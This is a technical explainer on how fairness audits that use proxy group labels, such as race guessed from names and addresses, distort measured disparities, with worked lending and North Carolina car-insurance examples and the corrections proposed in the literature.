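Suppose 100 loan applicants would repay, and the model approves 60 of them and refuses 40. In one population, half of the approved applicants and half of the refused ones belong to group 1. Both groups then have a true positive rate of 60%, so the gap is zero. In the other population, all 60 approved applicants belong to group 1 and all 40 refused applicants belong to group 0. The true positive rate is then 100% for group 1 and 0% for group 0, the largest possible gap.

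Each person has the same name, address, repayment outcome and decision in both populations. The proxy uses names and addresses, so it assigns the same labels in both, and the observed gap is the same. Any number the auditor reports is therefore badly wrong for at least one of the populations. The construction works for any model that approves some but not all of the people who would repay.

The proposition is worded more strongly than its proof supports. It states that the two populations also agree on how features relate to the true group, but the proof does not ensure this. In the lending version, approved applicants are evenly divided between the groups in one population and all belong to group 1 in the other. If the model's decisions are based on the features, then the features predict the group differently in the two populations, and an auditor with a separate file of features and true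 groups could tell the populations apart. The result therefore applies to an auditor who has no reliable information about the proxy's errors in the population being audited.

Kallus and colleagues consider an auditor who does know how the proxy relates to both the group and the decision. They show that the demographic parity gap still has more than one possible value if, for some part of the population, the proxy leaves both the group and the decision uncertain. A similar condition applies to the true and false positive rate gaps. Surnames and addresses nearly always leave such uncertainty. The range of possible values is narrower than in the construction by Awasthi and colleagues, and it shrinks as the proxy improves, but it narrows to a single value only when no such uncertainty remains.

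### Measuring the errors separately for each decision

Zhu and colleagues complete the equations without assuming independence. Their conversion is exact and uses the separate tables of error rates for approved and refused applicants. In the example with wealthier areas, an auditor who knew that the proxy correctly labelled 70% of approved members of group 1 would have found the 1,400 approvals and the gap of −10.5 points.

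Fabris, Esuli and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Fairness Under Unawareness of Sensitive Attributes*, turn this into a procedure. They assume the auditor has a small auxiliary file with true groups, perhaps from a voluntary survey, and can run the model on the people in it. The auditor divides that file into people the model approves and people it refuses, and trains a separate estimator of group shares on each part. The auditor then applies the two estimators to the real applicants to get the share of group 1 among the approved and among the refused, and calculates the approval rates from those shares. In their experiments, the separate estimators did better than a single one.

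This replaces an assumption with data that are often missing. For example, a voter file contains names, addresses and race but not the income and credit history that a lending model needs, so an auditor cannot run the model on it.

The North Carolina insurance data show that the matrix correction can make an estimate worse when independence fails. Xin and colleagues found that Black voters had premiums $2.66 a month higher than White voters by self-reported race, and $3.42 higher by proxy label. Solving the equations with their published confusion matrix for all five racial categories gives a gap of about $5.21, which is almost double the self-reported figure and further from it than the uncorrected $3.42. The matrix comes from the same voters, so the composition is exactly right, and the equations have a single solution. The error comes entirely from the failure of independence, because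 the correction treats all of the observed gap as a diluted version of the true one.

### Without the right composition

The composition figures used for the proxy groups must match the people being audited, and the composition changes with the relative sizes of the true groups even when the proxy's error rates stay the same. Suppose the same lender opens a branch in a region where group 1 makes up 10% of applicants instead of 30%. The proxy still labels 80% of group 1 and 90% of group 0 correctly, and the model still approves 40% of group 1 and 60% of group 0.

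| | Group 1 is 30% of applicants | Group 1 is 10% of applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Share of label 1 belonging to group 1 | 77.4% | 47.1% |
| Share of label 0 belonging to group 1 | 8.7% | 2.4% |
| Attenuation factor | 0.687 | 0.446 |
| Observed gap (points) | −13.7 | −8.9 |
| True gap (points) | −20.0 | −20.0 |

An auditor who divided the new observed gap by the old factor of 0.687 would report a gap of −13 points instead of −20, and might conclude that the model treats group 1 better in the new region, although the model has not changed.

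The error rates did not change either, and the auditor can use them to work out the new composition. Label 1 goes to 17% of applicants in the new region. If p is the share of group 1, then 0.8p + 0.1(1 − p) = 0.17, so

p = (0.17 − 0.10) ÷ (0.80 − 0.10) = 0.10.

Fabris and colleagues call this estimate "adjusted classify and count". It comes from quantification, a branch of machine learning that estimates how common a category is without trying to classify each individual correctly. Such estimates remain unbiased when group sizes change, as long as the distribution of features within each group stays the same.

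Medical researchers face the same choice when they use a test in a new population. Sadatsafavi, Pereira and Chen (2025) point out that using a disease marker unchanged assumes that its predictive values stay the same, while the usual adjustment for prevalence assumes that its sensitivity and specificity do. In a fairness audit, predictive values correspond to the composition of the proxy groups, and sensitivity and specificity correspond to the proxy's rates of correct labelling. Neither assumption is safe in general. The sensitivity and specificity of medical tests often vary with prevalence, because places with more disease also tend to have different kinds of patients.

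Race proxies have a similar weakness. BISG uses people's addresses, so how often it labels members of group 1 correctly depends on where they live. If group 1 is concentrated in a few neighbourhoods in one region and spread thinly in another, BISG will miss more of its members in the second region. Error rates are still usually better to carry over to a new population, because a change in group size does not by itself alter them. An auditor using BISG should measure them on people who live in places similar to those where the audited population lives.

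A published accuracy can describe either the composition of a proxy group or the rate of correct labelling within a true group. Xin and colleagues report an accuracy of 73.9% for their proxy for Black voters, which is the share of people labelled Black who reported being Black. The proxy correctly labelled only about 65% of the Black voters in the file. An auditor who took 73.9% as the rate of correct labelling and used it in another state would be making a mistake even if conditional independence held.

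Even within one population, the auditor cannot assume that a proxy group's overall composition holds among its approved applicants. Among people with label 1 in the original example, group 1 makes up 77% overall, but 70% of those the model approved and 84% of those it refused. Conditional independence keeps the proxy's error rates for each true group the same among approved and refused applicants, but when approval rates differ between the true groups, the same error rates produce different compositions. Nouri and colleagues make the corresponding point about predictive values among patients and healthy people.

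### Error rates within each outcome

For the true and false positive rate gaps, the mixing identity applies separately to applicants who would repay and those who would default, and each set has its own composition. The formulas that Awasthi and colleagues derive for true positive rates use the proxy's error rates among people with a positive outcome and the number of such people in each group.

The overall figures can be misleading. Suppose, as in the perfect-predictor example, that 1,800 members of group 1 would repay and 1,200 would default, and that the proxy correctly labels 90% of the repayers and 65% of the defaulters. In group 0, 5,600 would repay and 1,400 would default, and the proxy correctly labels 90% of both. Among defaulters, label 1 then covers 780 members of group 1 and 140 of group 0, and label 0 covers 420 and 1,260. Group 1 makes up 84.8% of the defaulters with label 1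 and 25% of those with label 0, so the attenuation factor is 0.598.

Suppose that an imperfect model approves 30% of the defaulters in group 1 and 20% of those in group 0, and that the error-rate version of the independence assumption holds. The true gap is 10 points, and the observed gap is about 6. Dividing the observed gap by 0.598, the factor for defaulters, recovers the 10 points. Dividing by 0.687, the factor for all applicants, gives 8.7. Using the correct numbers of defaulters with the overall error rates gives 8.4.

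This makes error-rate metrics harder to correct than approval rates. To measure the proxy's errors among defaulters, the auditor needs people whose true group, proxy label and repayment are all known. Voter files do not record repayment. A lender that has surveyed its borrowers could combine their answers with their repayment records, but only for people it approved.

### Proxies close to chance

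The equations have no single solution when the two proxy groups have the same mix of true groups. This happens when the proxy gives label 1 to the same share of each true group, or equivalently when its two error rates add up to one. For example, if the proxy gives label 1 to 30% of each true group, both proxy groups have the same mix as the whole population. Under independence, a model that approves 54% of the population then approves 54% of each proxy group, whether the true-group rates are 40% and 60% or 54% and 54%.

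A proxy that does worse than chance still contains information, but the auditor has to know that its labels are reversed. If it gives label 1 to 10% of group 1 and 80% of group 0, the observed gap is about +12 points and the attenuation factor is about −0.61, and dividing the gap by the factor again gives −20 points. Zhu and colleagues require a proxy that beats chance because their method estimates the error rates without any true group labels, so a reversed proxy could produce a second solution.

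With three or more groups, the equations can fail to determine every group's rate even if the proxy identifies some groups well. If the proxy assigns labels to Filipino applicants in the same proportions as to Latino applicants, the data cannot separate those two groups' approval rates, however well the proxy identifies everyone else.

When a proxy is close to chance, the equations still have a solution, but small errors in the observed rates become large errors in the answer. The corrected gap is the observed gap divided by γ, so its standard error (the uncertainty due to sampling) is 1/γ times as large. If the 10,000 applicants are a random sample, the standard error is about 1.1 points for the observed gap of −13.7 points and about 1.6 points for the corrected gap. With true group labels it would also have been about 1.1 points, so the auditor needs roughly 21,000 applicants with the proxy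 to match the precision of 10,000 with true labels. If group 1 makes up only 10% of applicants, the standard error of the corrected gap rises to 3 points.

If a proxy gives label 1 to 55% of group 1 and 45% of group 0, and group 1 is again 30% of the total, the attenuation factor is 0.084. A true gap of 20 points then shrinks to an observed gap of less than 2 points. In an audit of 10,000 people, the corrected gap has a standard error of about 12 points, so the audit could not reliably distinguish such a gap from none.

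These figures treat the error rates as known. Estimating them from a sample adds further uncertainty. *Probabilistic Approaches to Better Quantifying the Results of Epidemiologic Studies* explains that knowing how a measurement goes wrong makes it possible to remove the bias but not the extra variability. Nouri and colleagues give an example from a study of antibiotics in pregnancy and sudden infant death, which used medical records to check mothers' interview answers. Under the assumption that the errors were unrelated to the infant's death, the matrix method roughly doubled the estimated log odds ratio, from 0.12 to 0.23, and raised its standard error from about 0.15 to 0.21.

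Solving the equations amplifies the error from a violation of independence, just as it amplifies sampling error. In the North Carolina data, the proxy correctly labeled only 13% of the voters in the "Others" category. Based on self-reported race, their premiums were $2.53 a month higher than those of White voters, but solving the equations gives a difference of about $9.79.

Awasthi and colleagues tested whether the correction reduces error even though it makes the estimate less precise. They predicted whether each of 2,883 English and German footballers earned more than the median wage, guessed nationality from names, and estimated the true positive rate gap between the two nationalities. Conditional independence approximately held. The uncorrected estimate was off by 8.3 percentage points on average. When they estimated the attenuation factor from 250 players of known nationality and wage,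 the corrected estimate was off by 4.6 points. With 100 such players, the corrected estimate was off by 5.4 points, compared with 8.4 for an estimate computed directly from those players without the proxy.

The comparison was repeated on census data, with a model that predicted income and a proxy that guessed sex from almost the same features, so independence clearly failed. The corrected estimate was still more accurate than the direct one, but the uncorrected estimate was the most accurate of the three.

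## What a proxy-label audit reports when the assumption holds

When the independence assumption holds and there are two groups, an audit based on proxy labels reports the true gap multiplied by the attenuation factor γ. In the lending example γ is 0.687, so the audit reports a true gap of 20 points as 13.7 points.

The earlier subtraction gave γ as 0.774 − 0.087, which is group 1's share of the people with label 1 minus its share of those with label 0. The second share equals 1 − P(A=0 | Ã=0), so in general

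γ = P(A=1 | Ã=1) + P(A=0 | Ã=0) − 1.

### The same factor in error rates

In their 2021 paper, Awasthi and colleagues derived the factor for true positive rates and wrote it in a form that looks quite different. Let e₁ and e₀ be the proxy's error rates for groups 1 and 0, and let b₁ and b₀ be the sizes of the two groups as shares of the people being compared. Their formula is then

γ = |1 − e₁ − e₀| ÷ {[(b₀/b₁)(1 − e₀) + e₁] × [(b₁/b₀)(1 − e₁) + e₀]}.

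Multiplying the first square bracket by b₁ gives b₀(1 − e₀) + b₁e₁, which is the share of people with label 0. Multiplying the second by b₀ gives the share with label 1. The formula therefore simplifies to

γ = b₁ × b₀ × |1 − e₁ − e₀| ÷ [P(Ã=1) × P(Ã=0)].

For the lender's approval rates, this is 0.3 × 0.7 × 0.7 ÷ (0.31 × 0.69), which is again 0.687.

The two versions always agree except in sign, because Awasthi and colleagues measure the size of a gap and ignore its direction, so their γ is never negative. With q = P(Ã=1), group 1 makes up b₁(1 − e₁)/q of the people with label 1 and b₁e₁/(1 − q) of those with label 0. The difference between these shares is γ, which simplifies to b₁(1 − e₁ − q) ÷ [q(1 − q)]. Since q = b₁(1 − e₁) + b₀e₀, 1 − e₁ − q equals b₀(1 − e₁ − e₀), which gives the simplified formula.

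### Earlier work on misclassification

Medical statisticians studied this problem long before model audits. The usual significance tests for a two-by-two table assume that every classification is correct. In 1954, Bross found that when some diagnoses are wrong, the estimated proportions can be badly biased and the tests become less likely to detect a real difference.

In *Effects of Misclassification in Epidemiologic Studies* (1968), Gullen, Bearman and Johnson also accounted for mistakes in assigning people to groups, such as recording a smoker as a non-smoker. Their formula for the observed difference in disease rates multiplies the true difference by γ and by 1 minus the sum of the error rates for the disease. In their example, half the sample has the risk factor and all four error rates are 10%, so the observed difference is only 64% of the true one. An audit of approvals usually has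 errors only in the groups, because the lender's decisions are on record. With the same group error rates, it would report 80% of the true gap.

Aigner (1973), in *Regression with a binary independent variable subject to errors of observation*, studied the same problem in econometrics and proposed a correction. If an analyst regresses the decision on a label coded 1 or 0, the slope is the observed gap, so mislabelling biases the slope towards zero. The factor γ is the slope from regressing the true group on the label.

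### Size, sign and parity

γ is a difference between two shares, so it is at most 1, and it equals 1 only if every label is correct. Under the assumption, a two-group audit therefore never overstates the gap, apart from sampling error. Zhu and colleagues limit the shortfall to the true gap multiplied by 1 − γ, which equals P(A=0 | Ã=1) + P(A=1 | Ã=0). In the lending example, this limit is 20 × 0.313, or 6.3 points.

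Zhu and colleagues advise trusting an uncorrected audit only if the proxy is good and the true gap is small. When the gap is small, the error is small in percentage points, but the audit still misses 31% of the gap. The auditor also does not know the true gap, so Zhu and colleagues suggest judging its rough size from the history of the field.

The observed gap has the same sign as the true one whenever e₁ + e₀ is less than 1, which means that the proxy beats chance. Gullen and colleagues noted that it is enough for each error rate to be below 50%. This is not necessary, since a proxy that misses 60% of group 1 but mislabels only 10% of group 0 still gives the gap the correct sign. With the lender's applicants, that proxy's γ would be about 0.41.

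If the approval rates for the two labels are equal and γ is not zero, the true rates are also equal. The converse holds for any proxy, so a significance test on the labels raises false alarms no more often than one on the true groups. However, it misses more real gaps. Suppose the lender approves about 54% of its 10,000 applicants and the true gap is 3 points. A test at the 5% level would detect the gap about 79% of the time with the true groups, but only 48% with the proxy.

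Observed near-parity is weaker evidence because the true gap can be much larger. An observed gap of 2 points corresponds to a true gap of 2.9 points if γ is 0.687, but to 24 points if γ is 0.084, the value for the near-chance proxy described earlier.

The factor depends on the proxy and the population but not on the model. If an auditor uses one proxy to compare two models on the same applicants, both gaps shrink in the same proportion, so the fairer model still looks fairer. Zhu and colleagues found an exception when they audited models that predict reoffending on COMPAS, a dataset of criminal defendants, using race guessed from surnames. The guessed labels made random forests look fairer than decision trees, when they were actually less fair. For demographic parity with two groups, independence rules out such a reversal in a large sample, so either the assumption failed or the audit involved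 more than two groups.

All these guarantees require the assumption to hold exactly. *How far from non-differential does exposure or disease misclassification have to be* gives examples in which it holds only approximately and the observed association is larger than the true one.

### Accuracy is a poor guide to choosing a proxy

Two proxies with the same accuracy can have different attenuation factors γ. Suppose the groups are equal in size and the two error rates add up to 40%, so that the proxy labels 80% of people correctly. If each error rate is 20%, each proxy group is 80% pure and γ is 0.8 + 0.8 − 1 = 0.60. If the proxy instead mislabels 40% of group 1 and nobody in group 0, everyone with label 1 belongs to group 1. Label 0 then includes 40 mislabelled members of group 1 for every 100 members of group 0, so that proxy group is 71.4% pure and γ is 1 + 0.714 − 1 = 0.714.

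Awasthi and colleagues proved that this is the general pattern. With groups of equal size and a fixed total number of errors, γ is largest when the errors are divided as unevenly as possible. This runs against the intuition that a fair audit needs a proxy that works equally well for everyone. Their plots show that the best division is also at one extreme or the other when the groups differ in size, but then it matters which group gets the errors. The table shows this for the lender's 3,000 applicants from group 1 and 7,000 from group 0, with a true gap of −20 points:

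| Errors in group 1 | Errors in group 0 | Accuracy | γ | Observed gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 700 | 87% | 0.687 | −13.7 |
| 0 | 1,300 | 87% | 0.698 | −14.0 |
| 1,300 | 0 | 87% | 0.843 | −16.9 |
| 1,800 | 0 | 82% | 0.795 | −15.9 |

The proxy in the last row mislabels most of group 1 and is the least accurate of the four, yet its observed gap is closer to the true gap than those in the first two rows. This is because everyone it labels 1 belongs to group 1, and the 1,800 people it mislabels are a fairly small part of the large group it labels 0.

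The theorem concerns the uncorrected gap. An auditor who knows γ and divides the gap by it cares about the precision of the result, where the advantage can disappear. The corrected gap has a standard error of about 1.55 points with either the first or the third proxy, because the third gives label 1 to only 1,700 people.

Awasthi and colleagues also compared seven classifiers that guessed sex in census data, using each to audit a model that predicted income. The true gap in true positive rates was −11.5 points. The least accurate classifier, at 82.7%, gave the closest estimate, −12.0. One with an accuracy of 84.3% gave −14.5, and another with 83.8% gave −20.5. Accuracy was a poor guide to how well a classifier estimated the gap, but the experiment does not illustrate the theorem, because independence failed in these data and six of the seven estimates were larger than the true gap.

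### Three or more groups

With more than two groups, no single factor links the observed gaps to the true ones, and the gap between two groups can be overstated even when the assumption holds. Suppose the true approval rates are 20%, 50% and 80% for groups 1, 2 and 3. Everyone with label 1 is in group 1 and everyone with label 3 is in group 3, but 60% of people with label 2 are in group 2 and 40% are in group 3. The approval rate for label 2 is then 0.6 × 50% + 0.4 × 80% = 62%. The observed gap is 42 points between labels 1 and 2 and 18 points between labels 2 and 3, while the true gap between the corresponding groups is 30 points in both cases.

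The audit can also reverse the order of two groups, even when most people with each of their labels belong to the matching group. If the true rates stay the same but label 1 contains 55% group 1 and 45% group 3, while label 2 contains 80% group 2 and 20% group 1, the approval rates are 47% for label 1 and 44% for label 2. An auditor would conclude that the model slightly favours group 1 over group 2, when it approves group 2 far more often.

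Epidemiologists met this problem with graded exposures, such as light, moderate and heavy smoking. Dosemeci, Wacholder and Lubin (1990), in *Does nondifferential misclassification of exposure always bias a true effect*, gave examples in which the estimated effect for a middle category was too large or had the wrong sign, and others in which the whole trend reversed. *When will nondifferential misclassification of an exposure preserve the direction* (1994) shows that, for ordered groups, the overall trend keeps its direction if the true rates rise steadily from one group to the next and the average label also rises with the true group. This could help an auditor who guesses age bands, but racial categories have no natural order.

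Under independence, a proxy-label audit never overstates the largest gap, however many groups there are. The approval rate for each label is a weighted average of the true rates, so it lies between the lowest and highest of them. The gap between any two labels therefore can't exceed the largest true gap. In the first example, the largest observed and true gaps are both 60 points, because everyone labeled as group 1 or group 3 belongs to that group. If every label mixes all three groups, the largest observed gap is smaller than the true one.

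When the assumption holds, proxy labels cannot increase the difference between the largest and smallest group rates, which Tomar reports, but they can increase the average gap over all pairs of groups, which Zhu and colleagues report. For example, if groups 1 to 4 have true rates of 20%, 50%, 50% and 80%, the average gap over the six pairs is 30 points. If half the people with label 2 belong to group 1, half of those with label 3 belong to group 4, and the other labels are correct, the observed rates are 20%, 35%, 65% and 80%, and the average gap rises to 35 points.

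Equal rates across all the labels still imply equal rates across the true groups, provided the matrix correction has a single solution.

### Training a model with noisy labels

Developers can use the attenuation factor when they train a model to keep a gap small. A developer may want the most accurate model whose gap is at most τ, but have only noisy group labels. For this case, Lamy, Zhong and colleagues proved in *Noise-tolerant fair classification* (2019) that the true gap is within τ exactly when the observed gap is within τ × (1 − α − β). Here α is the share of people with label 1 who belong to group 0, and β is the share of people with label 0 who belong to group 1, so 1 − α − β is γ.

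The developer can therefore keep the existing training method and change only the allowed gap between the proxy groups. A lender that wants a true gap of at most 5 points should set this limit to at most 3.4 points. Setting it to 5 could leave a true gap of 7.3 points.

The theorem requires more independence than an audit does. An auditor examines one finished model, but a training method searches through many, and the rescaling must be correct for whichever one it selects. Lamy and colleagues assume that the noisy groups are mixtures of the true groups in all their features and outcomes, so nothing the model could use is related to the labelling errors within a true group. A proxy based on addresses would violate this assumption if the model also used addresses. The trained model also cannot take the group as an input, so it cannot apply a separate cut-off to each label, as the lender in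 the earlier example did to close its observed gap.

In one experiment, Lamy and colleagues used COMPAS records for 7,918 people and flipped each person's recorded race with 15% probability, as a data provider might do to protect privacy. Models trained with the rescaled tolerance came close to the intended true gap, while those trained with the original tolerance clearly exceeded it. A third method, which first tried to repair the labels, lost much more accuracy.

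A second experiment used 3,738 Black and White law students and a model that predicted who would pass the bar exam. Lamy and colleagues changed the recorded race of 20% of one group to imitate people who conceal their membership. The method still worked when its estimate of this percentage was somewhat wrong. In both experiments they added the noise at random, so independence held by design. The results therefore confirm the theorem but give no evidence about group labels guessed from names or photographs.

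### Adjusting a finished model

Equalised-odds post-processing, the adjustment method in the 2019 paper by Awasthi and colleagues, uses four approval probabilities, one for each combination of original decision and group. It then approves each person at random with the probability for their combination. The method chooses the probabilities that give the fewest errors while equalising the true and false positive rates across groups.

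The guarantee that noisy labels cannot widen either gap requires a limit on the noise as well as the error-rate version of the independence assumption. Among people with the same outcome, the proxy's two error rates must add up to at most 1, and each must be below 1. If the sum is less than 1, any gap that existed before shrinks.

Whoever uses the model must know each new person's true group, because the group determines which probability applies. This may work for an employer that records applicants' sex but trained its adjustment on older data with guessed labels, but not for a US credit card company, which usually has no record of race.

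The theorem holds because noisy labels make the method undercorrect. Suppose each combination of group and outcome has the same number of people. The model approves 90% of repayers in group 0, 70% of repayers in group 1, and 20% of defaulters in both. With the true groups, the method would lower group 0's true positive rate to 70%. If the labels are wrong for a random 20% of people, the two rates appear to be 86% and 74%, so the method sets probabilities that would remove a gap of only 12 points. Applied to the true groups, these probabilities lower group 0's rate to about 77%, which reduces the gap from 20 points to 7. The false positive rates stay at 20%. Accuracy falls from 80% to 77%, whereas using the true groups would have lowered it to 75%.

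If the labels are wrong for 60% of people instead, group 1 appears to be treated better. The method then lowers group 1's true positive rate further, to about 67%, and the gap grows to 23 points.

Awasthi and colleagues also tried the method with a real proxy. In data on drug use from 1,885 people, they guessed sex from neuroticism and agreeableness scores, with a 40% error rate. The independence assumption approximately held. For a model that predicted amphetamine use, the adjustment reduced the average true positive rate gap from 8.5 to 7.6 points and the false positive rate gap from 10.6 to 6.5. For cannabis, the false positive rate gap rose from 5.2 to 7.3 points. Awasthi and colleagues attribute the increase to the small samples, because adjusting with the true groups also widened that gap.

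## How violations bias the estimated disparity

Under the independence assumption, the observed gap is a shrunken version of the true gap. If the assumption fails, the observed gap also reflects how much the model's predictions differ between people of the same true group who have different proxy labels. This difference can make the true gap look larger, hide it or reverse its sign, and collecting more data does not remove the bias.

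### Splitting the observed gap in two

The observed gap is the slope from regressing the prediction Ŷ on the label Ã, Cov(Ŷ, Ã) ÷ Var(Ã). Covariance (Cov) measures how much two quantities rise and fall together. The variance (Var) of a label coded 1 or 0 is the share of people with label 1 times the share with label 0.

The law of total covariance splits the numerator into the average covariance within the true groups and the covariance between the groups' averages:

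Cov(Ŷ, Ã) = E[Cov(Ŷ, Ã | A)] + Cov(E[Ŷ | A], E[Ã | A]),

where E stands for an average. The within-group part is the residual covariance. The between-group part depends only on how the groups differ on average. Going from group 0 to group 1 changes the average prediction by the true gap, and it changes the share of people with label 1 by 1 − e₁ − e₀. The between-group part is therefore the true gap × (1 − e₁ − e₀) × b₁b₀, where b₁b₀ is the variance of A. Dividing by Var(Ã) turns everything that multiplies the true gap into γ, so

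observed gap = γ × true gap + residual covariance ÷ Var(Ã).

With two groups, this holds for any model and any proxy. Under conditional independence, the residual covariance is zero, so only the shrunken true gap remains. The same equation applies to the true positive rate gap when every quantity is computed among the people who would repay.

The last part of the equation, the residual term, is easier to interpret when written in approval rates. Within group a, the covariance is P(Ã=1 | A=a) × P(Ã=0 | A=a) × [r(a,1) − r(a,0)], where r(a, ã) is again the approval rate among members of group a with label ã. With the lender's 10,000 applicants and the usual proxy, which labels 80% of group 1 and 90% of group 0 correctly, this gives

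residual term = 0.224 × [r(1,1) − r(1,0)] + 0.295 × [r(0,1) − r(0,0)].

The residual term is negative if the model approves people with proxy label 1 less often than others in the same true group, and positive if it approves them more often. The audit exaggerates the disparity only if this term has the same sign as the true gap and outweighs the shrinkage.

Because the residual covariance is an average over the groups, violations in the two groups can offset each other. If label 1 is associated with an approval rate 21 points higher in group 1 and 16 points lower in group 0, the residual term is zero and the estimated disparity is the same as if independence held.

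The weights of 0.224 and 0.295 come from the proxy's errors and shrink as the proxy improves. If approval rates within each true group are 20 points lower for people with proxy label 1, the residual term is −10.4 points. With a proxy that mislabels 2% of group 1 and 1% of group 0, the residual term would be −1.2 points for the same difference in approval rates.

### Two violations with the same true gap

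Suppose the model approves 40% of group 1 and 60% of group 0, as before. The table compares a case where independence holds with two where it fails. All three have the same true gap and confusion matrix.

| | Independence holds | Lower approval with label 1 | Higher approval with label 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1, label 1 / label 0 | 40% / 40% | 35% / 60% | 45% / 20% |
| Group 0, label 1 / label 0 | 60% / 60% | 42% / 62% | 78% / 58% |
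| γ × true gap (points) | −13.7 | −13.7 | −13.7 |
| Residual term (points) | 0 | −11.5 | +11.5 |
| Observed gap (points) | −13.7 | −25.2 | −2.2 |
| Corrected gap (points) | −20.0 | −36.7 | −3.3 |

The middle case could arise if the proxy uses addresses and the model gives wealthier people more favorable predictions. The residual term then has the same sign as the true gap, and the audit reports a gap of 25.2 points instead of 20.

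The last case could arise if the lender favours applicants who appear to belong to group 1, perhaps because it expects a regulator to check its approvals with the same proxy. An audit would then show a gap of about 2 points, which many auditors would interpret as parity.

The matrix correction does not fix either audit. Dividing the observed gap by γ restores the true gap, but it also divides the residual term by γ:

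corrected gap = true gap + residual term ÷ γ.

Dividing by γ turns a residual term of 11.5 points into an error of 16.7 points, which is why the corrected gaps are 36.7 and 3.3 points. The near-chance proxy described earlier has a γ of 0.084, so the division would multiply any residual term by about 12.

Without conditional independence, an audit can also find a disparity where none exists. Suppose the model approves 54% of each true group, so the true gap is zero, but within each group its approval rate is 5 points lower for people with proxy label 1. The observed gap is then 2.6 points. Because a larger sample doesn't reduce this bias, the gap would be statistically significant in about two thirds of audits of 10,000 applicants and nearly all audits of 100,000.

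### Neighbourhood as a common cause

Chen and colleagues use two imaginary neighbourhoods of 100 applicants each to show how large the residual term can get. In the high-income neighbourhood, 70 applicants belong to an advantaged group and 30 to a disadvantaged one. In the low-income neighbourhood, the numbers are reversed. The proxy uses only the address, so it assigns everyone to the majority group in their neighbourhood.

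If the lender approves everyone in the high-income neighbourhood and nobody in the other, it approves 70% of the advantaged group and 30% of the disadvantaged group, a true gap of 40 points. But the audit compares the two neighbourhoods, so it reports a gap of 100 points. γ is 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4, so mixing reduces the 40 points to 16, and the residual term adds 84. The matrix correction would give a gap of 250 points, which is impossible.

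Their other example has a lender that favours the disadvantaged group at each income level:

| | Advantaged group | Disadvantaged group |
|---|---|---|
| High-income neighbourhood | 70 applicants, 70% approved | 30 applicants, 80% approved |
| Low-income neighbourhood | 30 applicants, 20% approved | 70 applicants, 30% approved |

The true approval rates are 55% and 45%, because most of the disadvantaged group lives in the low-income neighbourhood. The approval rates by proxy label are 73% and 27%, so the audit overestimates the gap as 46 percentage points when it is actually 10.

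Most of this overstatement comes from the difference in approval rates between neighbourhoods. If the lender treated neighbours alike and approved 73% of applicants in one area and 27% in the other, the audit would still report a gap of 46 points when the true gap was 18.4, an overstatement of 27.6 points. The lender's preference within neighbourhoods, to which Chen and colleagues attribute the overstatement, accounts for only the remaining 8.4 of the 36 points. It contributes because disadvantaged applicants in the richer area have a high approval rate, and the audit's proxy labels place them in the advantaged group.

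### How the cut-off changes the answer

An auditor who uses a high cut-off leaves some people without a label, so the two-group equation no longer covers everyone. Chen and colleagues derived a formula that does. It has three terms for each group, which simplify to two. The error in a group's measured approval rate is

The estimated approval rate for a group, minus its true approval rate, equals W × (approval rate of the wrongly included − approval rate of the correctly labelled) − M × (approval rate of the missed − approval rate of the correctly labelled). Here W is the share of people the proxy places in the group who are not members, and M is the share of true members the proxy misses. If predictions and proxy labels are conditionally independent given the true group, missed and correctly labelled members have the same approval rate, so the second term is zero. When this assumption fails,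 those rates can differ, and the wrongly included can also have a different approval rate from the rest of their true group, which changes the first term. The error in the estimated disparity between two groups is the difference between the errors in their estimated approval rates.

W is the share of people with the group's label who do not belong to the group. M is the share of group members who do not get the group's label, whether they get another label or none.

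One audit used about 17 million US mortgage applications from 2011 and 2012. The public records include race but not names, so the proxy for race used only the racial make-up of each applicant's census tract, a small area defined for the census. The audit measured the White acceptance rate accurately but underestimated the Black and Hispanic rates, so it overstated both groups' disparities with White applicants.

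The two parts of the formula had opposite effects on the estimated disparity. In mostly Black tracts, applicants who were not Black were accepted more often than their Black neighbours, so counting them as Black raised the measured Black acceptance rate and made the disparity look smaller. Black applicants who lived elsewhere were also accepted more often than those in mostly Black tracts, so failing to count them as Black lowered the measured rate and made the disparity look larger.

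Raising the cut-off leaves more people without a label, which gives them more weight in the bias. The share of applications without a label rose from 6.5% at a cut-off of 50% to 63% at a cut-off of 90%, and the overstatement of the disparity grew with it. Chen and colleagues warn against concluding that a low cut-off is better, because its error was smaller only because opposing errors offset each other, which may not happen in other data. In the comparison between White applicants and Asian or Pacific Islander applicants, the same method overstated the disparity at some cut-offs and understated it at others.

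An invented city shows how this happens even when the lender treats neighbours identically:

| Neighbourhood | Applicants | Share in group 0 | Approval rate for everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low income | 3,000 | 20% | 30% |
| Middle income | 4,000 | 55% | 50% |
| High income | 5,000 | 80% | 70% |

The true approval rates are 44.6% for group 1 and 60% for group 0, a gap of 15.4 points. With a 50% cut-off, the middle neighbourhood gets label 0 and the audit estimates the gap at 31.1 points. With a 75% cut-off, the middle neighbourhood is excluded and the estimate rises to 40 points. The higher cut-off produces purer proxy groups but a worse estimate, because the audit then compares only the richest and poorest areas.

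### Car insurance in North Carolina

Xin and colleagues measured the two parts of the observed gap separately in their file of 1.85 million North Carolina voters. They replaced each voter's car insurance premium with the average premium for that voter's self-reported race, then compared these averages across proxy labels. Within a race the replaced premiums do not vary, so any difference between labels comes from mixing alone. They then repeated the comparison with the original premiums. Subtracting one result from the other gives the residual part. The table shows monthly premiums in dollars above those of White voters:

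| | By reported race | Mixing alone | By proxy label | Residual part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 2.66 | 1.71 | 3.42 | +1.71 |
| Others | 2.53 | 1.33 | 2.93 | +1.60 |
| Hispanic | 3.55 | 2.52 | 3.32 | +0.80 |
| Asian | 2.04 | 1.68 | 1.77 | +0.09 |

Mixing shrank all four estimated gaps, because many people with minority labels were White and White voters had the lowest premiums. The residual part enlarged all four, but it outweighed the mixing only for Black voters and "Others". The proxy therefore overstated the disparities for those two groups and understated them for Hispanic and Asian voters.

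Since the premiums vary only by ZIP code, age and sex, the residual part must come from one of these. First names offer some clues to age and sex, but when Xin and colleagues controlled for both, the proxy still overstated the Black–White gap, giving $3.26 instead of $2.55. The main link is therefore the ZIP code, which the proxy also uses.

Across the 100 ZIP codes in the file, the proxy's count of Black voters rose by about 22 relative to the true count for every 100 Black voters a ZIP code had beyond its proportional share. (The paper defines this error as the true count minus the proxy's count, but its results match its confusion matrix only if the subtraction is reversed.) Black voters in ZIP codes with disproportionately many Black voters also tended to have higher premiums than other Black voters, and White voters in heavily White ZIP codes had lower premiums than other White voters.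 Within each race, then, the people most likely to be labeled "Black" lived where insurance cost more.

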